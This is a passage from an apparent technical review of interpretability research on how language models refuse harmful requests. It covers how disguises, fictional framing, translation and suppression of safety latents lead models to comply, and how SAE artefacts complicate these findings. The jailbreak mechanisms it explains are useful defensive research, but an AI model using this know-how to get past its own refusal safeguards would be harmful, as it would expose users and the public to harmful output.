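| Model refused | −18% | −30% | −10% | −5% |

In Llama, successfully disguising a harmful request lowered the activations of the refusal latents far more than those of the harm latents, which suggests that the model still detected the harm. In Gemma, activations fell in both groups, but those of the harm latents fell mostly at the template tokens after the request. Harm latents may contribute directly to refusal at those tokens, so the distinction between the two groups is less clear in Gemma.

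Research that doesn't use SAEs also suggests that models can detect harm and answer anyway. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

The figures in the table are correlational, and the way Yeo and colleagues chose the pairs makes a large fall in the refusal latents likely. In each successful pair, the model refused one version and answered the other, so any latent that tracks the decision will differ between the two, whether it caused the decision or only reflected it. GPT-4o may also have added explicit wording that was not in the disguised request. A stronger test would be to run the jailbreak with the refusal latents restored to their strengths on the open request and check whether the model refuses.

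Adding text gives a cleaner comparison because the request itself stays the same. When Yeo and colleagues appended suffixes that framed the request as fiction or satire, the refusal latents fell by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Directly suppressing the harm latents lowered the refusal latents by 50% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused a large drop, and suppressing the harm latents after that had little further effect. The suffix caused the drop in the refusal latents, but that doesn't establish that the drop caused the harmful answer.

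### What holds a safety latent down

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) investigated why latents that support refusal become inactive. They used transcoders, whose latents approximate what an MLP block computes, on five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They proposed that a latent can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other active latents suppress it.

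Suppose that a safety latent fires when its input exceeds 3. A harmful request contributes 5, but latents for storytelling contribute −4, leaving an input of 1. On a page about gardening, the input might also be 1, with nothing pushing it down. The latent's strength is zero in both cases, so a list of active latents can't tell them apart. Swain and Dutta therefore added up the negative contributions:

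suppression of latent f = |w_1| a_1 + |w_2| a_2 + …

Here a_s is the average strength of an active latent s, and w_s is the dot product of its decoder direction with f's encoder weights. The sum includes only latents whose w_s is sufficiently negative.

When Swain and Dutta set a single safety latent to zero, as many as 82.5% of refusals on prompts where that latent was active became harmful answers. They then had an attacking language model rewrite refused requests until the target model complied. With the rewritten requests, suppression of the highest-ranked latents rose two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by as much as 80%.

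This observation is only correlational. An elaborate rewrite tends to activate more latents than a short request, which could increase positive contributions as well as negative ones. The amplification experiment is better evidence because it left the text unchanged. Amplifying the suppressing latents on refused prompts lowered the safety latent's activation and led the model to give more harmful answers, while amplifying random latents had no such effect. Suppression can therefore cause a model to comply. But the amplified latents also feed into the rest of the network, so some of the effect may not have passed through the safety latent.

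The ranking also has a flaw. Swain and Dutta score each latent by multiplying three numbers: how strongly the prompts drive it, how strongly other latents suppress it, and how often ablating it ends a refusal. The first two are standardised, so below-average values are negative. A latent with −2 on both therefore gets the same score as one with +2 on both if their third values are equal, although the score is meant to be high only when all three are high.

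### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

The averages above could hide differences between jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja looked for a separate explanation of each one with a method called LOCA. It starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers, then changes the jailbreak's activations, one small step at a time, until the model begins to refuse. Each step alters one token along one SAE decoder direction v of length 1:

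h_new = h_jailbreak + (v · (h_original − h_jailbreak)) v

If the jailbreak activation is (1, 2), the original is (4, 3) and v is (1, 0), the new activation is (4, 2), because only the part along v changes to match the original activation. LOCA uses gradients to estimate which token and direction will bring the model's next-token prediction closest to its prediction for the original request. It recalculates these estimates after every step because one change can alter the effect of the next.

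Kumar and Ahuja drew on 10,800 attacks of 35 kinds and kept the pairs in which only the jailbreak had worked. The method needed few changes in all four models, although the layer at which it became effective varied:

| Model | Effective from about layer | Average number of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 |

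Adapted versions of the earlier methods from Yeo and colleagues and from Lee, Breck and Arditi usually failed even after 20 changes.

In Llama's early layers, most of the tokens LOCA chose were in the user's request. In the middle layers, it relied more on punctuation and on the template tokens after the request. This is consistent with the view that early layers process the content of a request and the refusal signal then collects near the end of the prompt. Explanations from later layers are therefore less informative, since a change at a template token may simply restore the refusal signal.

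One case study examined a role-play jailbreak with a request about illegal firearms. Strengthening one latent and weakening another at layer 11 of Llama was enough to make the model refuse. The strengthened latent fires at the start of the assistant's turn after harmful requests, and the weakened one fires after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a concept tied to refusal and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

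The explanation at layer 3 was much less convincing. Bringing back the refusal took five changes, involving latents for generic text, website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a latent that usually fires on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that latent.

The changes cause the model to begin refusing again, but they may not reverse what made the jailbreak work, because a model may have many ways of producing a refusal. A more direct test would apply the opposite changes to the original request and check whether the model then complies. The search also covers tens of millions of possible changes at each step, since there are 131,000 decoder directions and several hundred tokens, and some of these changes might restore a refusal whatever the directions mean. Running the same search over random directions would show how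 much the SAE contributes.

Kumar and Ahuja paired each token in the jailbreak with a token in the original request to decide which value to restore. Surprisingly, random pairing worked about as well as pairing by position or similarity. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry the same general safety information. If so, restoring a value may sometimes bring back a general sign of harm instead of undoing what the jailbreak did at that token.

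The labels may not describe the changes accurately either. LOCA moves the activation along a latent's decoder direction even when the latent is not firing, and other concepts can have components along that direction. The text that activates a latent is therefore a poor guide to what the change did.

Most of the results also count a reply as a refusal if its first token matches the start of the original refusal. But in about 10% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2's, the refusal and the successful jailbreak already began with the same word, and some jailbreaks produce a refusal followed by a harmful answer. When Kumar and Ahuja checked Llama's complete replies to 50 jailbreaks, LOCA still did better than the other methods.

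In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of latents that make a model's answers more harmful. For each of 265 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, they selected groups of latents connected with harmful words and amplified them in one layer of Gemma 2 2B at a time. A language model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Scores rose most often when the latents were in layers 14 to 25. Selecting latents using only the most relevant word worked about as well as using all the harmful words. The same latents had a much weaker effect on harmless versions of the prompts, so they seem largely specific to the original prompt.

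This shows that amplifying a few latents can make answers more harmful, but not that an ordinary jailbreak works by activating them. Amplifying latents for violence could make any reply more violent without affecting whether the model refuses. Das and colleagues counted a layer as vulnerable if the score rose at all, and with 26 layers per prompt, some increases could come from variation in the replies or the scoring. They may also have steered the base model, since they call the model Gemma-2-2B and refer separately to its instruction-tuned version. The base model would have had no refusal training to overcome.

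### Refusal in other languages

Translation is one way to get past a model's safeguards, and a latent that predicts refusal in English may not do so in another language. In an informal experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a researcher translated harmful prompts, with and without jailbreaks, into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, then tested whether how strongly each latent activated predicted refusal. One latent had a standardised coefficient of +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese, so higher activation went with refusal in English but with answering in Japanese. Many other latents that predicted refusal in English had a weaker or opposite relationship in other languages.

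The result is correlational, and much of it could be due to selection. Testing 16,000 latents at the 5% significance level used for English would produce about 800 apparent refusal latents by chance if all were usable and none were related to refusal. Such latents would have no consistent relationship with refusal in other languages. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Japanese reversal, which was statistically much stronger than the English result, though it was also a striking example picked from many.

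Labelling errors could instead explain the reversal. The model wrote only 30 tokens per reply, and another language model judged whether it had refused. A reader pointed out that Japanese refusals may open with a polite preamble, so the refusal itself might come after the cut-off. Nobody had checked the translations either. Steering with the latent in both languages would show whether its effect on refusal also reverses.

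The problem could also lie in the SAE. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages poorly, and that their latents can follow English patterns instead of the intended concept. Even a good SAE may use separate latents for the same concept in different languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many latents specific to one language, mostly in middle and late layers. A latent that appears to represent refusal could therefore represent the wording of English refusals.

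In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied eight languages more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B IT. For each language, they found the latents at the end of the prompt that best predicted whether the reply would be harmful (safety latents) and those that best identified the language. In Llama and Qwen, the decoder directions of the two groups were most similar in late layers, where the latents also predicted safety best. In Gemma, the two groups' directions remained largely separate. Languages shared safety latents mainly in the middle layers, and English had the least in common with the others. In one comparison, the top English and Hindi latents did not overlap, and their decoder directions were almost unrelated.

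Ablating safety latents changed how often the models gave harmful replies, but because of the overlap, it could also make them answer in a different language. An intervention developed in English may therefore have side effects in other languages that an English test would miss.

This causal evidence has an important limitation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so discarding the reconstruction error, rather than the ablation, could have caused a switch of language.

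The contrast between Gemma and the other two models may also come from differences in the SAEs. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen, following a recipe designed for chat models. For Gemma, they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs for all 42 layers, which exist as a full set only for the base model. Training SAEs for all three chat models on the same multilingual conversations would show whether Gemma keeps safety and language more separate than the other two do.

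## Feature splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The latents that a study links to refusal depend partly on the SAE it uses. SAEs trained on the same activations but with different widths, L0s or random seeds can divide the same information among their latents differently. Some findings about how a model refuses could therefore result from the choice of SAE rather than from the model itself.

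### Feature splitting

In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

A wide dictionary can hold narrower latents, and training for sparsity favours them. Suppose a request about weapons produces the activation h + w, where h is a direction for harm and w is one for weapons. A small dictionary might have a latent for h alone and leave w in the reconstruction error. A larger one can have a single latent for h + w, which reconstructs the whole activation. Once every harmful topic has a latent like this, the general latent for h is no longer needed for reconstruction.

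Feature splitting can upset the rankings that researchers use to find refusal latents. Suppose a small dictionary has a "harmful request" latent that fires at strength 9 on every harmful prompt and never on harmless ones. Its mean difference is 9, so it ranks above an unrelated latent that scores 4. In a larger dictionary, it splits into separate latents for weapons, fraud and drugs. Each still fires at 9, but only on its own third of the harmful prompts, so each scores 3 and ranks below the unrelated latent. Ranking by firing rate has the same problem, since each topic latent scores 1/3 where the original scored 1. Adding the three latents' strengths on each prompt restores the mean difference of 9, but the researcher must first know that they belong together.

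Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detected splits with a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that may use only k latents. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With one of the three topic latents above, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. Adding a second latent raises F1 to 0.8, and adding the third raises it to 1. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L". SAEs with a lower L0 had more splits.

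They don't consider splitting a serious problem when the pieces are easy to recognise, as they are here. It is more serious when a study's definitions depend on how general a latent is. Yeo and colleagues classed a latent as a refusal latent only if it was influential in all seven of their harm categories. If a real refusal latent had split by topic, its pieces would have failed this test, and Yeo and colleagues would have counted them as harm latents.

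A search that covers too few topics has the opposite problem. He et al. looked for refusal latents in the Qwen3 chat models using one example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant refuses. One example can't distinguish a latent for refusing in general from one for refusing to help with hacking.

### Absorption

In *absorption*, a general latent remains but does not fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Chanin and colleagues discovered this by studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they then trained a linear probe and found the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE that best matched the probe.

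None of the SAEs matched the probes' accuracy. One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

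Ablating the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the information about the word's first letter.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words on which the probe was right but none of the latents for the letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest ablation effect. This count is conservative because it omits words where several latents together replace the general one, or where the general latent still fires weakly. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs for other models. It was more common in wider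 and sparser SAEs.

Sparsity rewards absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. Suppose that h is a direction for harm and e one for explosives, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that requests about explosives are always harmful. Their activation is h + e, while other harmful requests give h. Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
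| --- | --- | --- |
| General latent: encoder weights | h | h − e |
| General latent: decoder direction | h | h |
| Explosives latent: encoder weights | e | e |
| Explosives latent: decoder direction | e | h + e |
| Strengths on h (general, explosives) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on h + e (general, explosives) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

With absorption, the general latent's input on h + e is (h − e) · (h + e) = 1 − 1 = 0, so one latent represents h + e instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the SAE moves from the first dictionary to the second, while the reconstruction stays exact. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer, but the result also holds if each has length 1. The total strength on h + e then falls from 2 to about 1.4. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption can still help it by freeing a place for another latent, which lets it reconstruct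 more of the activation.

If 20% of a study's harmful prompts concern explosives, the general latent is inactive on that 20%, so ablating it there does nothing. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model refuses requests about explosives without using its general concept of harm. Ablating the explosives latent would seem to confirm this, since that removes both e and h. The texts that activate the general latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap either, because all of them would be harmful.

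Absorption can also be partial. In one synthetic test by Chanin and colleagues, where the general feature varied in strength, the general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature was present alone, but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was present too. If the specific feature was present and the general feature was a quarter weaker than usual, the general latent didn't fire at all. A large drop in a harm latent's strength therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects less harm.

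### Merged latents and the wrong L0

Sparsity can also merge independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could represent them with six latents, two of which would fire for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one would fire. Similarly, a model might represent weapons and requests for instructions separately, while the SAE has a single latent for requests for weapon instructions. That latent would look like a specialised harm detector that the model itself doesn't have.

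Making the dictionary smaller isn't a solution, because narrow dictionaries merge concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than the model has features. If the features are correlated, mixing them into one latent lowers the reconstruction error. They call this mixing *feature hedging*, and it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but encourages splitting and absorption.

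An L0 that is too low has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using synthetic data with five features, of which two were active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features each picked up some of the fifth feature's direction when it tended to occur with those four, and some of the opposite direction when it tended not to.

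In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the dictionary of true features, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0 can therefore favour the wrong one. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

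Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model. As a guide to it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when the same features are mixed into several latents. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. Many public SAEs, including many in Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2, have an L0 below 100.

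A target of 200 isn't a general rule, though. The measure often has a broad minimum, so it is better for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one. In *A is for Absorption*, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

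For refusal, negative mixing is the more worrying kind. Recipes rarely occur together with harmful requests, so a latent for recipes in an SAE with too low an L0 could contain some of the direction opposite to harm. Amplifying it would then make the model refuse less, even if the model's concept of a recipe plays no part in refusal. Such mixing might partly explain why many of the latents that Prakash and colleagues ablated to stop refusals had labels about programming or punctuation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

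Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, provide separate evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee cleaner latents. They ran pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "space" meaning outer space or a gap, through GPT-2 small. They then checked whether the strongest latent was the same when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and different when it didn't. ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the two newer designs usually reconstruct activations better. Widening the dictionary improved results only up to a certain size. Refusal depends on similar distinctions, such as between killing a process and killing a person, but nobody seems to have run this test on a chat model.

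### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random seed used to initialise their weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

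SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only about 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A clear label therefore doesn't show that a latent would reappear in another training run.

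Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the instability, since a higher L0 reduces absorption but also reduces the overlap.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability improved with more training at k = 64 and k = 128, but stayed near zero at k = 256. This complicates the advice to raise L0, because an SAE with a high L0 may mix fewer features in each latent and still be hard to reproduce.

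In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unstable latents do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than 30%, but the model and dictionary were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

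Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. These results are fairly reassuring for refusal research, because a latent with a large causal effect is more likely to be stable. But they are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that matters only for harmful requests would hardly affect them.

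Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space. For example, in three dimensions, one SAE could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 2/3, so the SAEs share no latents under the 0.7 rule, even though both sets cover the whole space. If refusal depends on such a region, the individual latents will change from run to run, but removing all the latents that cover it should have a similar effect each time.

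Training several SAEs to check whether one latent is stable takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding* proposes a first check that takes less, predicting stability from six statistics of a single run. The check's AUROC was 0.87, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone did so 61% of the time.

Changes to training can also make SAEs more consistent between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) presents a method that did this for both ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that another design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable only because the SAEs being compared had started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope, a public release, so agreement between those SAEs isn't independent evidence.

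### Whether there is a true dictionary

Early SAE researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The differences between seeds are evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties.

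One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE into it and measure the reconstruction error. In an SAE for GPT-2 with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half as wide, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Inserting such latents tended to lower the error, so the smaller SAE had missed information that they captured.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five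 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The evidence against atomicity is the weakest of the three. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model could also use a direction as a single unit even if that direction can be written as a sum of others. Still, the three results together make it unlikely that any existing SAE provides the one correct list of a model's features.

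Leask and colleagues reply that SAEs can still be useful, and recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE as one practical way of dividing the activations. Whether this is good enough for refusal research depends on the claim. If ablating a group of latents makes a model answer harmful requests, and ablating comparable random groups doesn't, then its refusals depended on what those latents carried, even if another SAE would divide it differently. But the claim that Llama 3.1 8B has ten refusal latents is about a particular dictionary, since another SAE could give a different number.

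### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general latents while adding specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. During training, its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation without the others, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720:

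loss = ‖x − x̂_2048‖² + ‖x − x̂_6144‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_65536‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the formula leaves out the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

The explosives example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general harm latent is among the first 2,048 and the explosives latent comes later. On the activation h + e, the smallest reconstruction can't use the explosives latent. Its squared error is 1 if the general latent fires, because the reconstruction is then h, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore increases the error of every reconstruction that leaves out the explosives latent. If both latents are among the first 2,048, no reconstruction leaves it out, so absorption can still happen.

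On the first-letter test, the improvement was large. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Decoder directions also overlapped less, which suggests fewer merged latents. Training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also report better scores for isolating concepts, but they measured this with SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin later advised against using.

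Matryoshka training still carries a particular risk of feature hedging in the smallest group of latents, which is in effect a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified version of the method. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same latents in different runs or at different sparsity levels. The gain on absorption was measured with a spelling test, where a word's first letter is certain. Harm is a vaguer category, so it isn't clear that the gain would be as large for refusal.

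### Which refusal findings could be artefacts

Joad and colleagues found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and a tail of latents specific to one or a few kinds. Feature splitting could produce this pattern from a single refusal mechanism. If a general refusal latent splits into versions for legal, medical and other requests, each version ranks highly for only one kind and looks like part of the tail. Absorption would shrink the core further, because a general latent that fails to activate on one kind of request drops out of the ranking for that kind. A narrow dictionary could make the core look larger by merging kinds of refusal that the model represents separately.

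But the SAE can't explain all of the variety, because the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed without one also differed between kinds of request. The model probably represents some kinds of refusal differently, though the number of latents in the core and the tail may depend on the dictionary. To test the tail latents, one could remove the core's directions from their decoder directions and steer with what remains, much as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for "short". If the model no longer refuses, the tail latents caused refusals only through the core directions they contained.

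*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* warns of splitting and absorption in its results. Several of the latents it links to refusal, such as those for hedges, apologies and the word "Please", could be pieces of one latent for polite, formal replies.

A harm latent that stops activating during a jailbreak is even harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt asks for a bomb recipe as part of a thriller, and the SAE has a latent for villains' plans in fiction that has absorbed the harm direction. The general harm latent could then be zero even though the model represents the harm as strongly as before. In Llama, Yeo and colleagues found that successful disguises barely lowered the activation of the harm latents, so absorption is not much of a concern for that result. However, part of the large fall in the activation of the refusal latents could be a switch to other latents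 that carry the same signal.

Absorption can resemble suppression. In the earlier table, the general latent's encoder weights are h − e, so anything in an earlier layer that writes e lowers that latent's input. Swain and Dutta's measure would count this as suppression of a safety latent, even though the model's representation of harm is no weaker. But they found that amplifying the suppressing latents led to more harmful answers, which absorption alone wouldn't explain.

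### Checking a refusal latent

The most direct check for absorption is to measure how much of the harm signal each latent supplies. Chanin and colleagues describe a version for linear probes. If p is the probe's direction, then:

share of latent i = f_i (d_i · p) ÷ (x · p)

Suppose the harm latent fires on a direct request but not on its jailbreak version, while the probe's signal x · p is 10 on both. If the latent for fictional villains fires at 20 on the jailbreak version and has d_i · p = 0.3, it contributes 6 of the 10, so it has taken over most of the harm latent's role. If x · p instead falls to 2 on the jailbreak version, the model's own harm signal has probably weakened. The probe needs training examples with varied wording, because otherwise a change of style could also lower x · p.

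A second check is to repeat the search in SAEs of several widths, which both Gemma Scope releases offer for chat models. For each topic, the researcher can then compare the share of harmful prompts on which the candidate latent fires. If a general latent fires on 95% of them in the narrow dictionary and its closest match in the wide one fires on 60%, the researcher should look at which latents fire on the prompts the match misses. It is best to keep L0 similar across widths, then vary it separately.

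Whether a finding depends on the SAE's training seed needs a separate check, which is possible for some of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. A researcher can look for a latent with a similar decoder direction in each copy trained with a different seed, and test whether it fires on the same prompts. If there is no such latent, the finding may still hold for a group of latents. To test this, the researcher can select a group from each copy by the same rule, ablate each group, and compare the refusal rates. Similar effects would suggest that the SAEs capture the same part of the model's activity but divide it differently among their latents.

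Testing latents in groups is also the best protection against splitting. A k-sparse probe for harmful requests can suggest which latents to group, since adding each piece of a split latent should noticeably improve the probe's score. This works less well for absorption, where dozens of specific latents may each cover only 1% of the prompts. There, the group should include the latents that contribute most of the harm signal on prompts where the general latent is inactive.

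## Comparison with linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe or steering vector can be built from a modest set of labelled prompts, while training an SAE takes hundreds of millions of tokens of activations. If SAEs capture a model's concepts well, this extra training should produce better detectors of harmful requests or better defences against jailbreaks. SAEs have mostly performed worse than linear probes at detection. Steering results are more favourable to SAEs, but a simple prompt or filter sometimes works as well.

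### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known negative result for SAEs. They trained classifiers to recognise requests with harmful intent and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe can use every coordinate of the activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A probe limited to a few SAE latents has fewer ways to do that.

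The harmful training prompts came from the benchmark HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They labelled prompts by the user's intent, so a harmful prompt kept its label even if the jailbreak worked. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

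All the classifiers read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training set. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new prompts of the familiar kinds. On the unfamiliar ones it did clearly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

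The SAEs' training text was one possible explanation for their weaker performance. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this chat model were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs on conversations did no better than fine-tuning, and neither did resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference. This result counts against the idea that an SAE only needs more harmful requests in its training text, although the measurements were noisy enough to hide a modest gain.

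Part of the problem was the reconstruction error, which is unavailable to a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction. With the original SAE, this probe scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar prompts. With a fine-tuned SAE, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. The SAE therefore seems to have discarded information that helps a probe generalise.

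The comparison covers one concept in one model, and the linear probe's score was nearly perfect, so the SAE could at best have matched it, which it did not. However, the SAE helped improve the data used to train the probe. The researchers inspected the latents that best separated the two training sets and found one that activated on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned them too and generalised less well.

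Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly, missed some, or represented accidental differences just as clearly as the real ones.

The team cut back its research on improving SAEs, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them, and SAEs had been found to have faults such as absorption. The team kept SAEs as one tool among several and moved on to other topics, including how fine-tuning changes a model and how to interpret reasoning models.

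### Other probing studies

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from 113 classification tasks, which ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences and compared it with five standard methods that use the raw activations. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B.

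Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks a method by its score on validation data and only then sees its test score. This avoids overstating SAE performance, as trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have done. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the practitioner's test score. With plenty of training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

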